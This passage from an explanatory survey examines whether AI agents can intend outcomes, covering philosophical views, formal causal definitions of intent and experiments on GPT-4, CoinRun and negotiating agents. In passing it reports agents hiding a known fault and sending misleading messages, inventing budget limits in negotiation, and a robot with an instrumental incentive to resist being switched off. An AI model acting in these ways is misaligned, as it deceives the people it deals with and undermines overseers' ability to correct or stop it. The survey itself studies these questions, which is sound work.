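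If Goldstein and Levinstein are right, the model itself represents the board, but that doesn't mean it wants to win. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about the theory that a model's words are about the world because the model maps its internal states onto the world. Even if that theory is true, it leaves open whether the model does the mapping intentionally.

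Searle could also deny that the kind of aboutness Othello-GPT has is genuine intentionality. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* treats genuine intentionality as a relation between a subject and an object presented to that subject. If that is right, showing that a system's internal states track the world is never enough to show that it has genuine intentionality, and the disagreement is again about consciousness.

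### Whose aims does a character have?

An actor playing Macbeth doesn't intend to kill Duncan. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests describing chatbots in a similar way. A chatbot plays a character, so people can use ordinary psychological words for the character without attributing human traits to the model. When a chatbot appears to deceive someone, it may be playing a character who deceives. The objection to AI intent is that the aims belong only to the character the model is playing. An actor also has aims of his own, such as giving a good performance, but a language model may have none.

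Beckmann and Butlin (2026) reply in *Where is the Mind?* that this picture underrates how stable some characters are. Developers train models to act by default as a helpful assistant, and this assistant can persist while the model plays another character. The paper cites research in which an assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refused harmful requests, but a model that had taken on the character more deeply did not.

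The theatre comparison also fits agents less well than chatbots. Macbeth's dagger is a prop, but when an AI agent "plays" someone buying a plane ticket, money leaves the user's account. This doesn't prove that the agent intends the purchase, but calling the behaviour role-play doesn't by itself explain why the agent compares prices, corrects its mistakes and stops once it has the ticket. Shanahan himself has since pointed out, in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), that if a chatbot's words are not the model's own, it is unclear whose they are.

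### Prediction and function

Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) set a much weaker requirement for machine intentions. Someone playing chess against a computer can't work out its moves from its circuits, but can predict them by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett called this taking the *intentional stance*. He argued that a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted this way really has the beliefs and desires attributed to it, because being predictable in this way is all it takes to have them.

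Goldstein and Levinstein attribute intentions only to systems whose behaviour is complex enough that beliefs and desires are the *best* explanation of it. This excludes thermostats, which predictably keep a room warm, because a simple description of the switch explains their behaviour just as well. For a coding agent that divides up a task, runs tests and tries again when they fail, they think talk of beliefs, desires and intentions seems natural.

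They also give reasons for doubt. A user sets the agent's goals, the agent may remember nothing from one session to the next, and its training may have given it a patchwork of tendencies rather than a coherent set of aims. The first two objections are weak, since employees adopt goals that their managers set, and an intention can last only an hour. The third is more serious because small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change what a language model does. If replacing one word of its instructions with a synonym would have made the shop agent abandon the repair, it is hard to say the agent was committed to it. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, but suggest that each session might contain a separate agent with its own aims, or that a stable aim such as pleasing the user might lie behind the variation.

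Ned Block raised a deeper objection to relying on behaviour. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length. It could seem as intelligent as a person while only looking up replies. Most people conclude that what happens inside a system matters too.

*Functionalists* accept this but deny that the inside must be biological or conscious. They hold that an intention is any state that plays the role of an intention, such as settling what to do, guiding action and lasting until the task is done. On this view, an AI agent with such a state has an intention. Williams adds that a model's states may have some features of intentions and lack others. In that case, listing the features present would be more informative than answering yes or no.

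Finding such a state is difficult. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a method in which researchers list the typical functions of beliefs, desires and intentions, and classify an internal state by the list it matches. The paper argues that findings about a model's internals are fragile without evidence about its behavior. A single matching state might also not be enough for the agent to have an intention. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, argues that designers of AI agents need to give them capacities directed at consistency and unity of purpose. A state that guides the repair of a payment page is a poor candidate for the agent's intention if the rest of the system keeps working towards a different goal.

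Under functionalism, the case for intentions is thus reasonable for an agent that keeps to a plan through one task, but the case for intentions that last across tasks is much weaker. Someone who thinks intention requires consciousness can accept the same evidence and still say that the agent only behaves as if it had an intention.

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, reject the search for an inner property. They argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in social life, and that researchers should study when people start to treat AI systems as agents. They warn that companies can use talk of AI agency to shift blame onto their products. The warning is useful, but it concerns the consequences of attributing agency. A court deciding whether to treat a system as having intended something still needs grounds for its decision, and how people already talk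 about the system is only one possibility.

### What would have the intention?

If the shop agent does intend to get the payment page working, it isn't obvious which thing has the intention. The shop owner sees one name and one conversation. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* lists the components behind them: model weights, retrieved memories, safety filters, several separate runs of the model and the software that coordinates them.

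The *weights*, the numbers that training fixes in a model, are a poor candidate for the thing that has the intention. The same weights may run both the shop's agent, whose goal is to get a fault repaired, and the card company's agent, whose goal is to avoid admitting the fault. The hardware is little better, because a service may process successive messages from one conversation in New York, Texas and California, while each machine handles many other conversations.

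Beckmann and Butlin therefore take seriously the *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs through one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that little more than the transcript passes from one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little for anything to persist through them. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also uses stored results of its earlier processing. In a small experiment, they took a conversation in which a model had come to present itself as a conscious being, and edited those stored results without changing the text. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original stored results and a "language model" every time with the edited ones. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that more than the transcript carries over.

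In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers describes what people talk to as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", tied to the memory of a conversation. The prefix lets him discuss how these states work without first deciding whether they are genuinely mental. He prefers to identify a quasi-agent with a *thread*, which can continue even if the service switches to a different model halfway through.

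The intention might instead belong to the character. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends the view that characters have minds and exist within conversations, even when several models help produce them. Beckmann and Butlin consider a version in which a new mind begins when a conversation pushes the model from one stable character into another. They admit it is awkward that the new mind would start with access to its predecessor's intentions.

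The whole agent program, including its files and tools, seems the best candidate for having the kind of intention Bratman describes. If the shop agent's conversation grows too long, the program can start a new instance that reads the plan and continues from there, so the plan outlasts every instance that uses it. The file and the surrounding software may be all that stays the same from one instance to the next. That would weaken the objection that the file is only a diary, which doesn't share its owner's intentions, because a diary's owner remains the same person from day to day.

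The choice of bearer also matters if intention requires consciousness. Birch thinks the only plausible candidates for consciousness are a single step of processing and the physical hardware. A single step produces only one fragment of text, so it can't carry out a plan, and the hardware serves many users with conflicting aims. If he is right and intention requires a conscious bearer, whatever follows the shop agent's plan can't intend it.

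The choice of bearer could also matter in court. Suppose the agent wrote on Monday that it would hide a fault from the card company, and a fresh instance sent a misleading message on Tuesday. If the bearer is the whole program, Monday's note is the agent's statement of its plan. If the bearer is the running instance, the note comes from a different agent, and it shows what Tuesday's instance intended only if that instance read the note and acted on it.

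## Formal definitions of intent for artificial agents

Computer scientists have tried to define intent precisely enough to calculate whether an agent has it. Most of their definitions depend on whether the agent would still have had a reason to act as it did if the outcome had been going to happen anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were certain to grow regardless, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow.

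The question doesn't mention consciousness, so people who disagree about whether intention requires it can still agree on the answer.

### A garage fire as a causal model

To apply a formal definition of intent to a particular case, researchers build a *causal model*. The model lists what can vary in the situation and gives a rule for how each variable depends on the others. The variables are the agent's decisions; chance events, which depend on the decisions, on one another and on luck; and utilities, which measure how good the result is for the agent. In a diagram of the model, arrows run from causes to effects.

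In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. Suppose that the garage is worth 60 to Bob and that the insurer pays 100. Let D be 1 if Bob sets the fire and 0 if he leaves the garage alone. Let F, I and C be 1 if the garage burns, the insurer pays and the car is destroyed, and 0 if not. The rules are:

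F = D; I = F; C = F

Bob's utility = 100 × I − 60 × F

Setting the fire gives Bob 100 − 60 = 40. Leaving the garage alone gives him 0, so he sets the fire.

An analyst guarantees an outcome by replacing its rule with a fixed value and leaving the other rules unchanged. If the analyst fixes I at 1, the insurer pays no matter what Bob does. Leaving the garage alone then gives Bob 100, more than the 40 he gets from the fire, so the guarantee removes his reason for setting the fire. Bob therefore intended the payment. If the analyst fixes C at 1 instead, Alice loses her car no matter what Bob does, but leaving the garage alone still gives him 0. He would still rather set the fire, so he did not intend the loss of the car.

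The same test covers means as well as ends. If F is fixed at 1, perhaps because somebody else is about to burn the garage, Bob loses the garage and collects the insurance even if he doesn't set the fire. He gets 40 either way, so leaving the garage alone is as good as setting the fire, which is enough to satisfy the test. Bob therefore intended the garage to burn, even though he would have preferred to keep both the garage and the money.

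### Why outcomes come in minimal sets

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, developed much of this method. They assume that an agent has probabilities for what might happen and utilities for the possible results, and that it chooses the action with the highest *expected utility*, the average utility weighted by probability. Their definition has three parts:

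1. An agent intends an *action* if it had at least one alternative and no alternative had a higher expected utility. A person with epilepsy doesn't intend a seizure, because there was no alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say the same of Davidson's climber at the moment his grip loosened.
2. By that action, the agent intends to *affect* something, such as whether the insurer pays, if it belongs to a minimal set of things with the following property: fixing them all as the action would leave them makes some alternative at least as good.
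3. The agent intends to *bring about* a particular outcome if it intends to affect the thing in question, the action might produce that outcome, and no other outcome the action might produce would be better for the agent.

A case with two insurance policies shows why the definition uses sets. If Bob has two policies that each pay 100, the fire is now worth 140 to him. If the first payment is guaranteed, leaving the garage alone gives him only 100, so he would still set the fire to get the second. The same holds if the second payment is guaranteed instead. An analyst who guaranteed one payment at a time would therefore conclude that Bob intended neither. Guaranteeing both makes leaving the garage alone worth 200, which is more than the fire is worth, so he intended both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's own example is a man who plants a bomb at the table where two people he wants dead are having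 lunch, and who would have planted it to kill either one alone.

Using sets creates a new problem, because an analyst could add Alice's car to the two payments and the enlarged set would still pass. The set therefore has to be *minimal*, meaning that no smaller set inside it would also pass. Removing the car makes no difference to Bob's choice, so the car doesn't belong. Both payments stay in the set because removing either one does make a difference.

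An earlier definition by Kleiman-Weiner and others depends on whether the agent would choose differently if the outcome were prevented, rather than if it were guaranteed. It gives the same answer for the simple garage fire, since Bob would not burn the garage if the insurer were certain to refuse to pay. But Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, points out that this kind of test fails when Bob has two insurance policies. If one insurer refuses, Bob still makes 40 from the other, so he would set the fire anyway and would seem to intend neither payment.

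### The recommender and the sleeping user

The third part of the definition deals with actions that go wrong. Suppose a doctor removes part of a cancer patient's lung because nothing else can save him, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend his death. The definition gets this right because it treats the best outcome the operation might have had as the intended one.

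Ward and colleagues show that it gives the wrong answer in another case. They describe an algorithm that recommends videos and earns utility when the user watches. The user is equally likely to want comedy or drama, and the algorithm can tell which. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content, and the user watches anything that is addictive or matches their taste. The algorithm always shows addictive content. On some evenings the user falls asleep with the app running. Suppose that such a night earns the algorithm 8 units of utility and ordinary watching earns 1.

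The best outcome for the algorithm is that the user falls asleep and the app runs all night. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition therefore wrongly implies that the algorithm intends the app to run all night, even though nothing it shows affects whether the user falls asleep. The definition also wrongly implies that the algorithm doesn't intend the user's ordinary watching, even though it shows addictive content to bring that about.

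Ward and colleagues avoid this by asking about an outcome in a particular *setting*, which is one complete way that chance could turn out. For example, the user might want drama and stay awake. They also replace the single action with a *policy*, a rule for what to do given what the agent observes. An agent with policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if there is an alternative policy π′, and a set of outcomes Y in settings W that includes this outcome in this setting, such that:

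EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ with Y fixed, in the settings W, as π would have left it)

EU stands for expected utility, and both Y and W must be minimal. For Bob, π is setting the fire, π′ is leaving the garage alone, Y is the insurance payment, and the formula becomes 40 ≤ 100.

When the user is awake and wants drama, the algorithm intends them to watch, because showing comedy would be just as good if their watching were guaranteed. When the user is asleep, the app runs all night whatever the algorithm shows. Guaranteeing that result changes nothing, so a minimal W excludes it, and the algorithm does not intend the app to run all night.

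Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An agent therefore can't intend what it believes it can't affect. To show why belief matters, they give the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he did not intend to kill his uncle in that way, even though he wanted him dead and caused his death.

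### Intent and instrumental goals

An *instrumental goal* is one that an agent pursues only as a means to something else. In Ward and colleagues' example, a robot built to fetch coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. If any of these steps were guaranteed, the robot could skip it, so the robot intends each of them, including staying switched on, which nobody gave it as a goal.

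Everitt and others had already formalised a related idea, the *instrumental control incentive*. Roughly, an agent has such an incentive over an outcome if setting that outcome separately, without changing anything else the agent does, would alter its utility. Ward and colleagues prove that intent and control incentives share the same graphical criterion. An agent can intend an outcome only if the causal diagram has a path of arrows from its decision to the outcome and on to its utility. In the garage diagram, no arrow leads from Alice's car to Bob's utility, so he can't have intended its loss, whatever the numbers are. If such a path exists, some choice of rules and probabilities would make the outcome intended, but the actual ones may not.

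Bob can have a control incentive over Alice's car without intending to destroy it. Suppose he holds a grudge against her and values the car's destruction at 50. The fire is now worth 100 − 60 + 50 = 90, and he has a control incentive over the car because he would lose 50 if it survived. But if the insurance payment were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would be worth 100, which is more than 90. The minimal set therefore contains only the payment, so he did not intend to destroy the car. If he valued its destruction at 70, the fire would be worth 110. Guaranteeing only the payment or only the car's destruction would then not make leaving the garage alone as good as the fire, so he would intend both.

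The threshold is 60, the value of the garage. Bob intends to destroy the car only if he would burn his garage to do it even if he already had the insurance money. This is a reasonable way to separate a reason for acting from a welcome side effect, but a jury might not accept it. A man who dislikes his neighbour, knows the fire will destroy her car and looks forward to it could well have her loss as part of his "conscious object", even if he values that loss less than his garage.

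### Ashton's definitions from criminal law

All these tests are for direct intent. Ashton applies two of them to a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. Under both tests, he does not intend to kill the passengers, since he would plant the bomb even if they were going to survive. English law can still treat him as intending their deaths, because he foresees them as virtually certain.

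Ashton's other paper of that year, *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), therefore starts from criminal law. It lists ten requirements for sensibly asking whether an agent intends something. Several concern the observer, who needs workable notions of probability and cause and a reliable model of the world to compare with the agent's own. The agent must be able to choose its actions, predict their results with a causal model, make plans that can depend on circumstances, and prefer some states of the world to others. A learning system that is still trying actions at random has no plan, so it is hard to say that it intends the results. A model-free learner, such as the warehouse robot that turns left at the pillar, is a doubtful case because it plans only implicitly.

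Under Ashton's definition, an agent *directly* intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action could cause the result, and aims at it. The result need not be likely or actually happen. Someone who plants a fake bomb, believing it is real, has the same intent as if it were real.

"Aims at it" is the hard part to define for a machine. Ashton originally counted an agent as aiming at a result if it foresaw that some alternative was less likely to cause that result. He defended this as what courts do in practice, since someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires can hardly deny aiming to harm them. But the condition is far too broad. Bob foresaw that leaving the garage alone was less likely to destroy Alice's car, so he would count as directly intending its loss. Taking nearly any foreseen and avoidable risk would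 count as direct intent. Ashton later dropped the condition and suggested asking whether the agent would have chosen differently if the result had been impossible, but this test fails in the case with two insurance policies.

Under *means-end* intent, an agent that directly intends a result also intends any necessary intermediate result that its actions cause. Ashton cites an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, regardless of his ultimate aim.

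An agent *obliquely* intends a side effect if it intends some other result and believes that the side effect is almost certain. Ashton allows the side effect to be almost certain either given the action or given that the agent achieves what it intends. The second option matters if the bomb on the plane is unreliable. If it has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably survive, but they will almost certainly die if the owner's plan succeeds. Ashton takes this option from a Home Office draft bill. The direction in *Woollin* mentions only what is virtually certain to result from the defendant's actions, so the unreliable bomb would be a much harder case under it.

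### Was a 98% risk obliquely intended?

Suppose Bob believed there was a 98% chance that Alice would lose her car. Ashton's formula compares this probability with a threshold, C, but doesn't specify C's value. Bob obliquely intended the loss if C is 95%, but not if C is 99%.

The result also depends on why the car has a 2% chance of surviving. In one case, the car survives only if the fire fails to catch. Bob can collect the insurance only if the fire catches, so the car's loss is certain given that his plan succeeds. On the second measure, he therefore obliquely intended the loss, whatever the threshold. In another case, the fire is certain to catch, but there is a 2% chance that Alice will have driven the car to work. Both measures then give 98%, and whether Bob obliquely intended the loss depends on the threshold.

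English juries apply a test of "virtual certainty" that has no numerical threshold. The car has only a one in fifty chance of surviving, but Bob could have had that chance in mind, and jurors could reasonably disagree about whether the car's destruction was virtually certain. For an offence that requires only recklessness, they would not need to decide this, because Bob consciously took an unjustified risk.

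The threshold is harder to apply to AI agents because they can repeat an action thousands of times. Ashton notes that even a tiny chance of harm can grow into a high chance that at least one harm occurs. If an agent has a one in a thousand chance of wrongly deleting a customer's records on each job, and the jobs are independent, a company that runs it ten thousand times is more than 99.99% certain to cause at least one such loss. The company foresees the harm as virtually certain over the whole run, even though it takes only a small risk on each job. The formula can be applied to a single job or to the whole run, so its user has to decide first which counts as the action. Treating the whole run as one action would have odd results, since a large enough delivery firm is also virtually certain that one of its vans will hit someone.

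An agent does not always obliquely intend a result that is nearly certain to follow from its action. For example, a robotic surgeon might operate on a patient who will probably die in surgery but will certainly die without it. Even if death during the operation were 98% likely, the robot would not obliquely intend it, because death is the opposite of its aim. Ashton's formal definition excludes such cases.

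### Ulterior intent and software with a fixed policy

Ashton's last definition, *ulterior* intent, covers what an agent intends to do later. An agent has ulterior intent now if it foresees a circumstance in which it would act with intent to cause a result, and is already committed to acting that way if the circumstance arises. For example, Bob has ulterior intent on Monday if he buys petrol that day, having already decided to burn the garage on Friday if the street is empty. The definition matters for offences such as *spoofing*, in which a trader places an order on a financial market intending to cancel it before anyone accepts it.

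Commitment is easier to prove in a program with a fixed policy than in a person, because the program will do the same thing whenever the same circumstances arise. Ashton suggests that, under the English law of attempts, a system whose policy includes a crime in any circumstance might be committing an offence as soon as someone deploys it. This goes too far because, as Ashton also explains, an attempt requires an act that is more than merely preparatory, and switching a system on may fall well short of that. Nearly every large AI system would also do harm in some strange circumstance, so the definition can't usefully separate dangerous systems from ordinary ones unless it limits how remote the circumstance can be.

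### When behaviour is enough

Ward and colleagues define *behavioural intent* in a way that doesn't require a list of an agent's utilities and beliefs, which a court or regulator will rarely have. An observer builds a causal model of the agent's surroundings, fixes an outcome and sees whether the agent's policy changes. If Bob puts the matches away once he has the insurance money, he behaviourally intended to get it. The outcomes and settings must again be minimal.

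Ward and colleagues prove that behavioural intent matches *subjective* intent, the kind defined by the agent's own beliefs and utilities, under two conditions:

1. The agent always chooses a policy with the highest expected utility, whatever an observer changes in its surroundings.
2. It keeps to its original policy only if that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

The second condition deals with ties. When somebody else is about to burn the garage, Bob gets 40 whether or not he strikes a match. If he strikes it anyway, his behaviour doesn't change, and an observer will miss that he intended the garage to burn.

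The proof also uses one causal model for both definitions. An observer applying the proof to a real agent must therefore assume that the agent understands the situation as the observer does.

A system can also meet the behavioural test for intent without having any intent. If someone keeps a room at 20 degrees by other means, a thermostat stops switching on the heating, so by this test it intended the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the more closely a system fits the description of a rational agent. Whether the thermostat has intent therefore requires a separate judgement, such as Goldstein and Levinstein's requirement that beliefs and desires be the best explanation of what the system does.

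Guaranteeing an outcome can also change an agent's behaviour for reasons unrelated to whether it intended that outcome. If Bob learns that his insurer will pay whatever happens, he may leave the garage alone because he suspects a police trap. Ward and colleagues found a possible case of this in GPT-4, which translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user claimed to know them already. GPT-4 may have refused because it recognised what the instructions were for only when the user named the explosive, and not because it had originally intended to teach the user.

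Checking that a set is minimal can also be impractical. Twenty yes-or-no outcomes form more than a million possible sets, even before the observer considers settings, and Ward and colleagues accept that nobody can check them all in practice. An observer can still guarantee a single outcome and see whether it was a sufficient reason on its own, but this test would miss both payments when Bob has two insurance policies.

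### Which alternatives count

Every version of the test compares what the agent did with something else it could have done, and the choice of alternative can change the result. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Daniel is a philanthropist who values each school and each clinic he supports at 1. He can fund a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, or one that supports two schools and five clinics. Each costs 1 to run, so they are worth 8 and 6, and he chooses the first. If the alternative is doing nothing, he intends to support both schools and clinics, because doing nothing would be as good only if both were guaranteed anyway. But if the alternatives include the second programme, guaranteeing the five schools is enough, because the second programme would then give him five schools and five clinics, worth 9 after costs. He then seems to have intended to support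 only the schools. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by comparing his choice only with doing nothing.

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, what an agent intends depends on which alternatives his action is compared with. Suppose a man can save either George or both Tom and Jim, but saving Tom and Jim would ruin his new shoes. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, so he saves George. He intends only to save George if the alternative is doing nothing, but he also intends to spare his shoes if the alternative is saving Tom and Jim. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want the second result, so they suggest that the comparison include what society sees as the moral choice.

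This is awkward for a court, because the jury's view of what a defendant *ought* to have done would affect its finding about what he intended. It is better to accept that "Why did you save George?" can mean "rather than nobody" or "rather than Tom and Jim", and that these questions have different true answers. The court can then choose the question the offence raises and say which one it is answering. Choosing still takes judgement, but it doesn't change what was in the man's mind.

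### Agents that choose badly

People often fail to choose the option they consider best, and AI agents may too. Suppose Bob knew he could sell the garage for 110, a gain of 50, but burned it in a fit of temper for a gain of 40. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition then gives results that no criminal court would accept. By its first part, he did not intend to set the fire, because an alternative had a higher expected utility. If the comparison includes the sale, he intended no outcome either, because the sale was already better even with no outcome guaranteed.

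If an analyst infers utilities from whatever an agent does, every choice counts as the best one, and the assumption that agents choose the best option rules out no behaviour. This is the problem with replying that Bob's temper shows he valued the fire more than the sale. Ward and colleagues' formula works better here because it requires only *some* alternative that passes the test, so an analyst can compare the fire with leaving the garage alone and find that Bob intended the payment. However, their link between behaviour and subjective intent still depends on the agent choosing the best option.

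The utilities can cause problems even for an agent that always chooses well. Ashton asks whether the plane's owner would gain anything from an insurance payment without an explosion, a situation that could not arise. In the garage model, money is worth 100 to Bob however he gets it. If the analyst had instead made the payment worth 100 only if the garage burns, guaranteeing it would have left Bob with 0 when he left the garage alone, and he would not have intended the payment. Both versions predict the same ordinary behaviour. For a language-model agent, whose training leaves no written list of what it values, the choice between such versions is a hypothesis about the agent that needs its own evidence.

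### One decision or many

Ward and colleagues define intent only for a single decision. Their definition can still apply to an agent that takes many steps, because an analyst can treat the agent's whole policy, which specifies what it will do in every situation it meets, as one choice made at the start. They argue that this also captures commitment, since the policy already includes the later actions.

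This suits a system that follows a fixed policy better than one that revises its plans. The agent that agreed to the Davos sponsorship may have begun by looking for a free speaking slot and considered paying only when the conversation turned to payment. If its whole policy counts as one choice, an analyst can ask whether it agreed to pay as a means to the slot, but not when it formed that intention. The timing matters because criminal law usually requires the defendant to have the intent at the time of the act. The shop agent is a harder case because it writes a misleading plan on Monday and sends the message through a fresh instance on Tuesday. That involves at least two decisions, and the analyst has to settle whether one agent made both before applying a formula for one agent's single decision.

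## How intent in an AI agent is inferred, and how people judge it

Applying these definitions to a real AI agent requires evidence of what it was trying to do. Investigators can study what the agent did, read what it wrote while doing it, or measure the activity inside its model. If the case goes to trial, jurors may weigh that evidence, and they bring their own idea of what intent is.

### Guaranteeing an outcome and watching the agent

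The test for behavioural intent is whether an agent changes its behaviour when an observer guarantees an outcome in advance. Ward and colleagues applied this test to other researchers' published results on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on these levels still ran to the end when the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, even when they put it directly in front of the agent. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its route. Another agent, trained on levels with the coin in varied places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by this test only the second agent intended to get the coin.

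On the standard levels, both agents would run to the right and collect the coin. An observer could tell their aims apart only by changing the game. An investigator with the log of a single incident is in a similar position to someone who has watched only the standard levels.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. A user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, provided they had no allergy. Ward and colleagues took the change in advice as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

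In another exchange, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 agreed, but if it mentioned an apple, GPT-4 kept hinting. When they added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered the user towards "monkey" and, once the user had said it, moved on to "banana".

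These were demonstrations on single exchanges. GPT-4's training could also explain the aspirin result, if it discouraged medical advice to anyone who had no professional help on the way. The banana result is stronger because the apple version, which served as a control, showed that mentioning a fruit was not enough to make GPT-4 stop.

### Was the crash intentional?

After a fatal accident, nobody can repeat the event with a different outcome guaranteed. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose calculating what other policies would have done. Their method needs the agent's policy and a model that gives the probability of each next state after each action. For a car that hit a pedestrian, a computer works out the probability of a collision under the car's own policy (p), under the policy most likely to cause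 one (p_max) and under the policy least likely to (p_min). Two measures follow:

scope of agency = p_max − p_min

intention quotient = (p − p_min) / (p_max − p_min)

Suppose the probability of a collision could have been anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on how the car drove, and the car's policy made it 80%. The scope of agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the car had a lot of influence over whether there was a collision. The intention quotient is (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.875, so the car drove almost as if it were trying to hit someone. For a whole journey, the method averages the quotient over every moment, giving more weight to moments when the car had more influence.

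Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the method on a simulated crash on a slippery road, where a parked truck hid the pedestrian. They decided beforehand to count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided the scope of agency was at least 0.5. The crash gave a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of 0.18, so the result was inconclusive. They then varied how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. Over 21 scenarios, including the original, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope 0.50, which they counted as evidence of intent. Another car's policy produced a quotient of 0.14, which counted as evidence against it. A third car's quotient stayed at about 0.53 even after 100 scenarios, so that result was also inconclusive.

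*Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, presents this analysis as a way to determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm. It would help show that a car had little influence over a crash, but it is less good at separating an aim from a side effect. When Bob burned his garage for the insurance money, he made the loss of Alice's car certain, and he could have made it impossible by leaving the garage alone. His scope of agency and intention quotient for that loss are therefore both 1, the maximum, even though he was not trying to destroy the car. Similarly, a car that drives very fast to deliver a parcel could get a high quotient for hitting pedestrians.

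Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out the agent's beliefs, which is one reason they claim to find only incomplete evidence of intent. The method also needs an accurate model of everything relevant to the crash, and investigators often won't have one.

### Persistence and bluffing

Courts often infer purpose from persistence. A man who tries a locked door, then a window and then the skylight is probably trying to get into the building. Gervais and Nay tested whether AI agents persist similarly. They asked an agent to build a working web server with a login system, then created obstacles, such as removing software it needed or corrupting its settings. In fifty trials, the agent never switched to a different goal and almost never just repeated a failed command. When it gave up, it explained what had stopped it, and in several of these trials it had already written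 complete code that the obstacles prevented it from running.

The agent succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together. Gervais and Nay suggest that small workarounds had no chance of working in that case, so the agent had to change its whole approach, sometimes by switching to another programming language. This kind of adaptation would count as evidence of purpose in a human.

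In their other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. One had instructions to keep the cost low and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. Every negotiation ended in agreement. The agents regularly invented budget limits and cost constraints, although their instructions did not mention these tactics.

The first result shows that the agent kept to an assigned goal through technical difficulties. It did not change its goal in any of the fifty trials, but even if the trials were independent, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 6%. The agent also had one clear instruction and no obvious reason to abandon it, so the result is little evidence of how an agent with several aims or vague instructions would behave, like the one that agreed to the Davos sponsorship.

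The agents invented their budget limits, but this doesn't show whether they intended to deceive. An agent with no information about its budget may have been playing the part of a negotiator, and human negotiators often claim to have a limit. The experimenters could test whether the buyer's agent was using the claim to get a lower price by having the seller accept the buyer's price at the start. If the agent then stopped mentioning a limit, this would suggest that it was. To show deception, the experimenters would also need evidence that the agent internally represented the claim as false and aimed to make the seller believe it.

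An AI coding agent, Claude Code, built both experiments, ran them and made the first assessment of the results, with little human direction. Gervais and Nay treat this as a further sign of how autonomous such systems are, but it also means an AI system helped decide what counted as a change of goal or a misstatement. Nay also founded Norm Ai, a company that sells AI agents for legal and compliance work, so he has a commercial interest in how people see such agents. None of this shows that the results are wrong, but other researchers should repeat the experiments before a court relies on them.

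### A score for intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose combining several kinds of behaviour into one score. They use "intentionality" to mean purposive behaviour. In their Functional Intentionality Test, evaluators give a system from 0 to 4 points for each of the following:

- *purpose*: whether it keeps to a stable goal
- *foresight*: whether it anticipates the consequences of its actions
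- *volition*: whether it starts tasks without being prompted
- *temporal commitment*: whether it keeps to a plan over time and through interruptions
- *coherence*: whether its steps and explanations fit together

The average determines the system's level. An average below 1 is level 0, from 1 to just under 2 is level 1, from 2 to just under 3 is level 2, from 3 to just under 3.6 is level 3, and 3.6 or more is level 4.

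Chiappetta and Mahari give the example of a system that drafts contracts for a lawyer, revises them without being asked and suggests negotiating positions. They estimate its overall score at about 3.0 but don't score the five criteria separately. Suppose evaluators give it 4 for purpose because it keeps to its goals in very different settings, 3 for foresight because it anticipates delayed consequences, and 3 for volition because it starts multi-step revisions by itself. They also give it 3 for temporal commitment because it keeps to a long plan despite mild disruption, and 2 for coherence because its reasoning sometimes breaks down. The average is (4 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2) / 5 = 3.0, so the system is at level 3. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest that a lawyer should have to approve important clauses from a system at this level.

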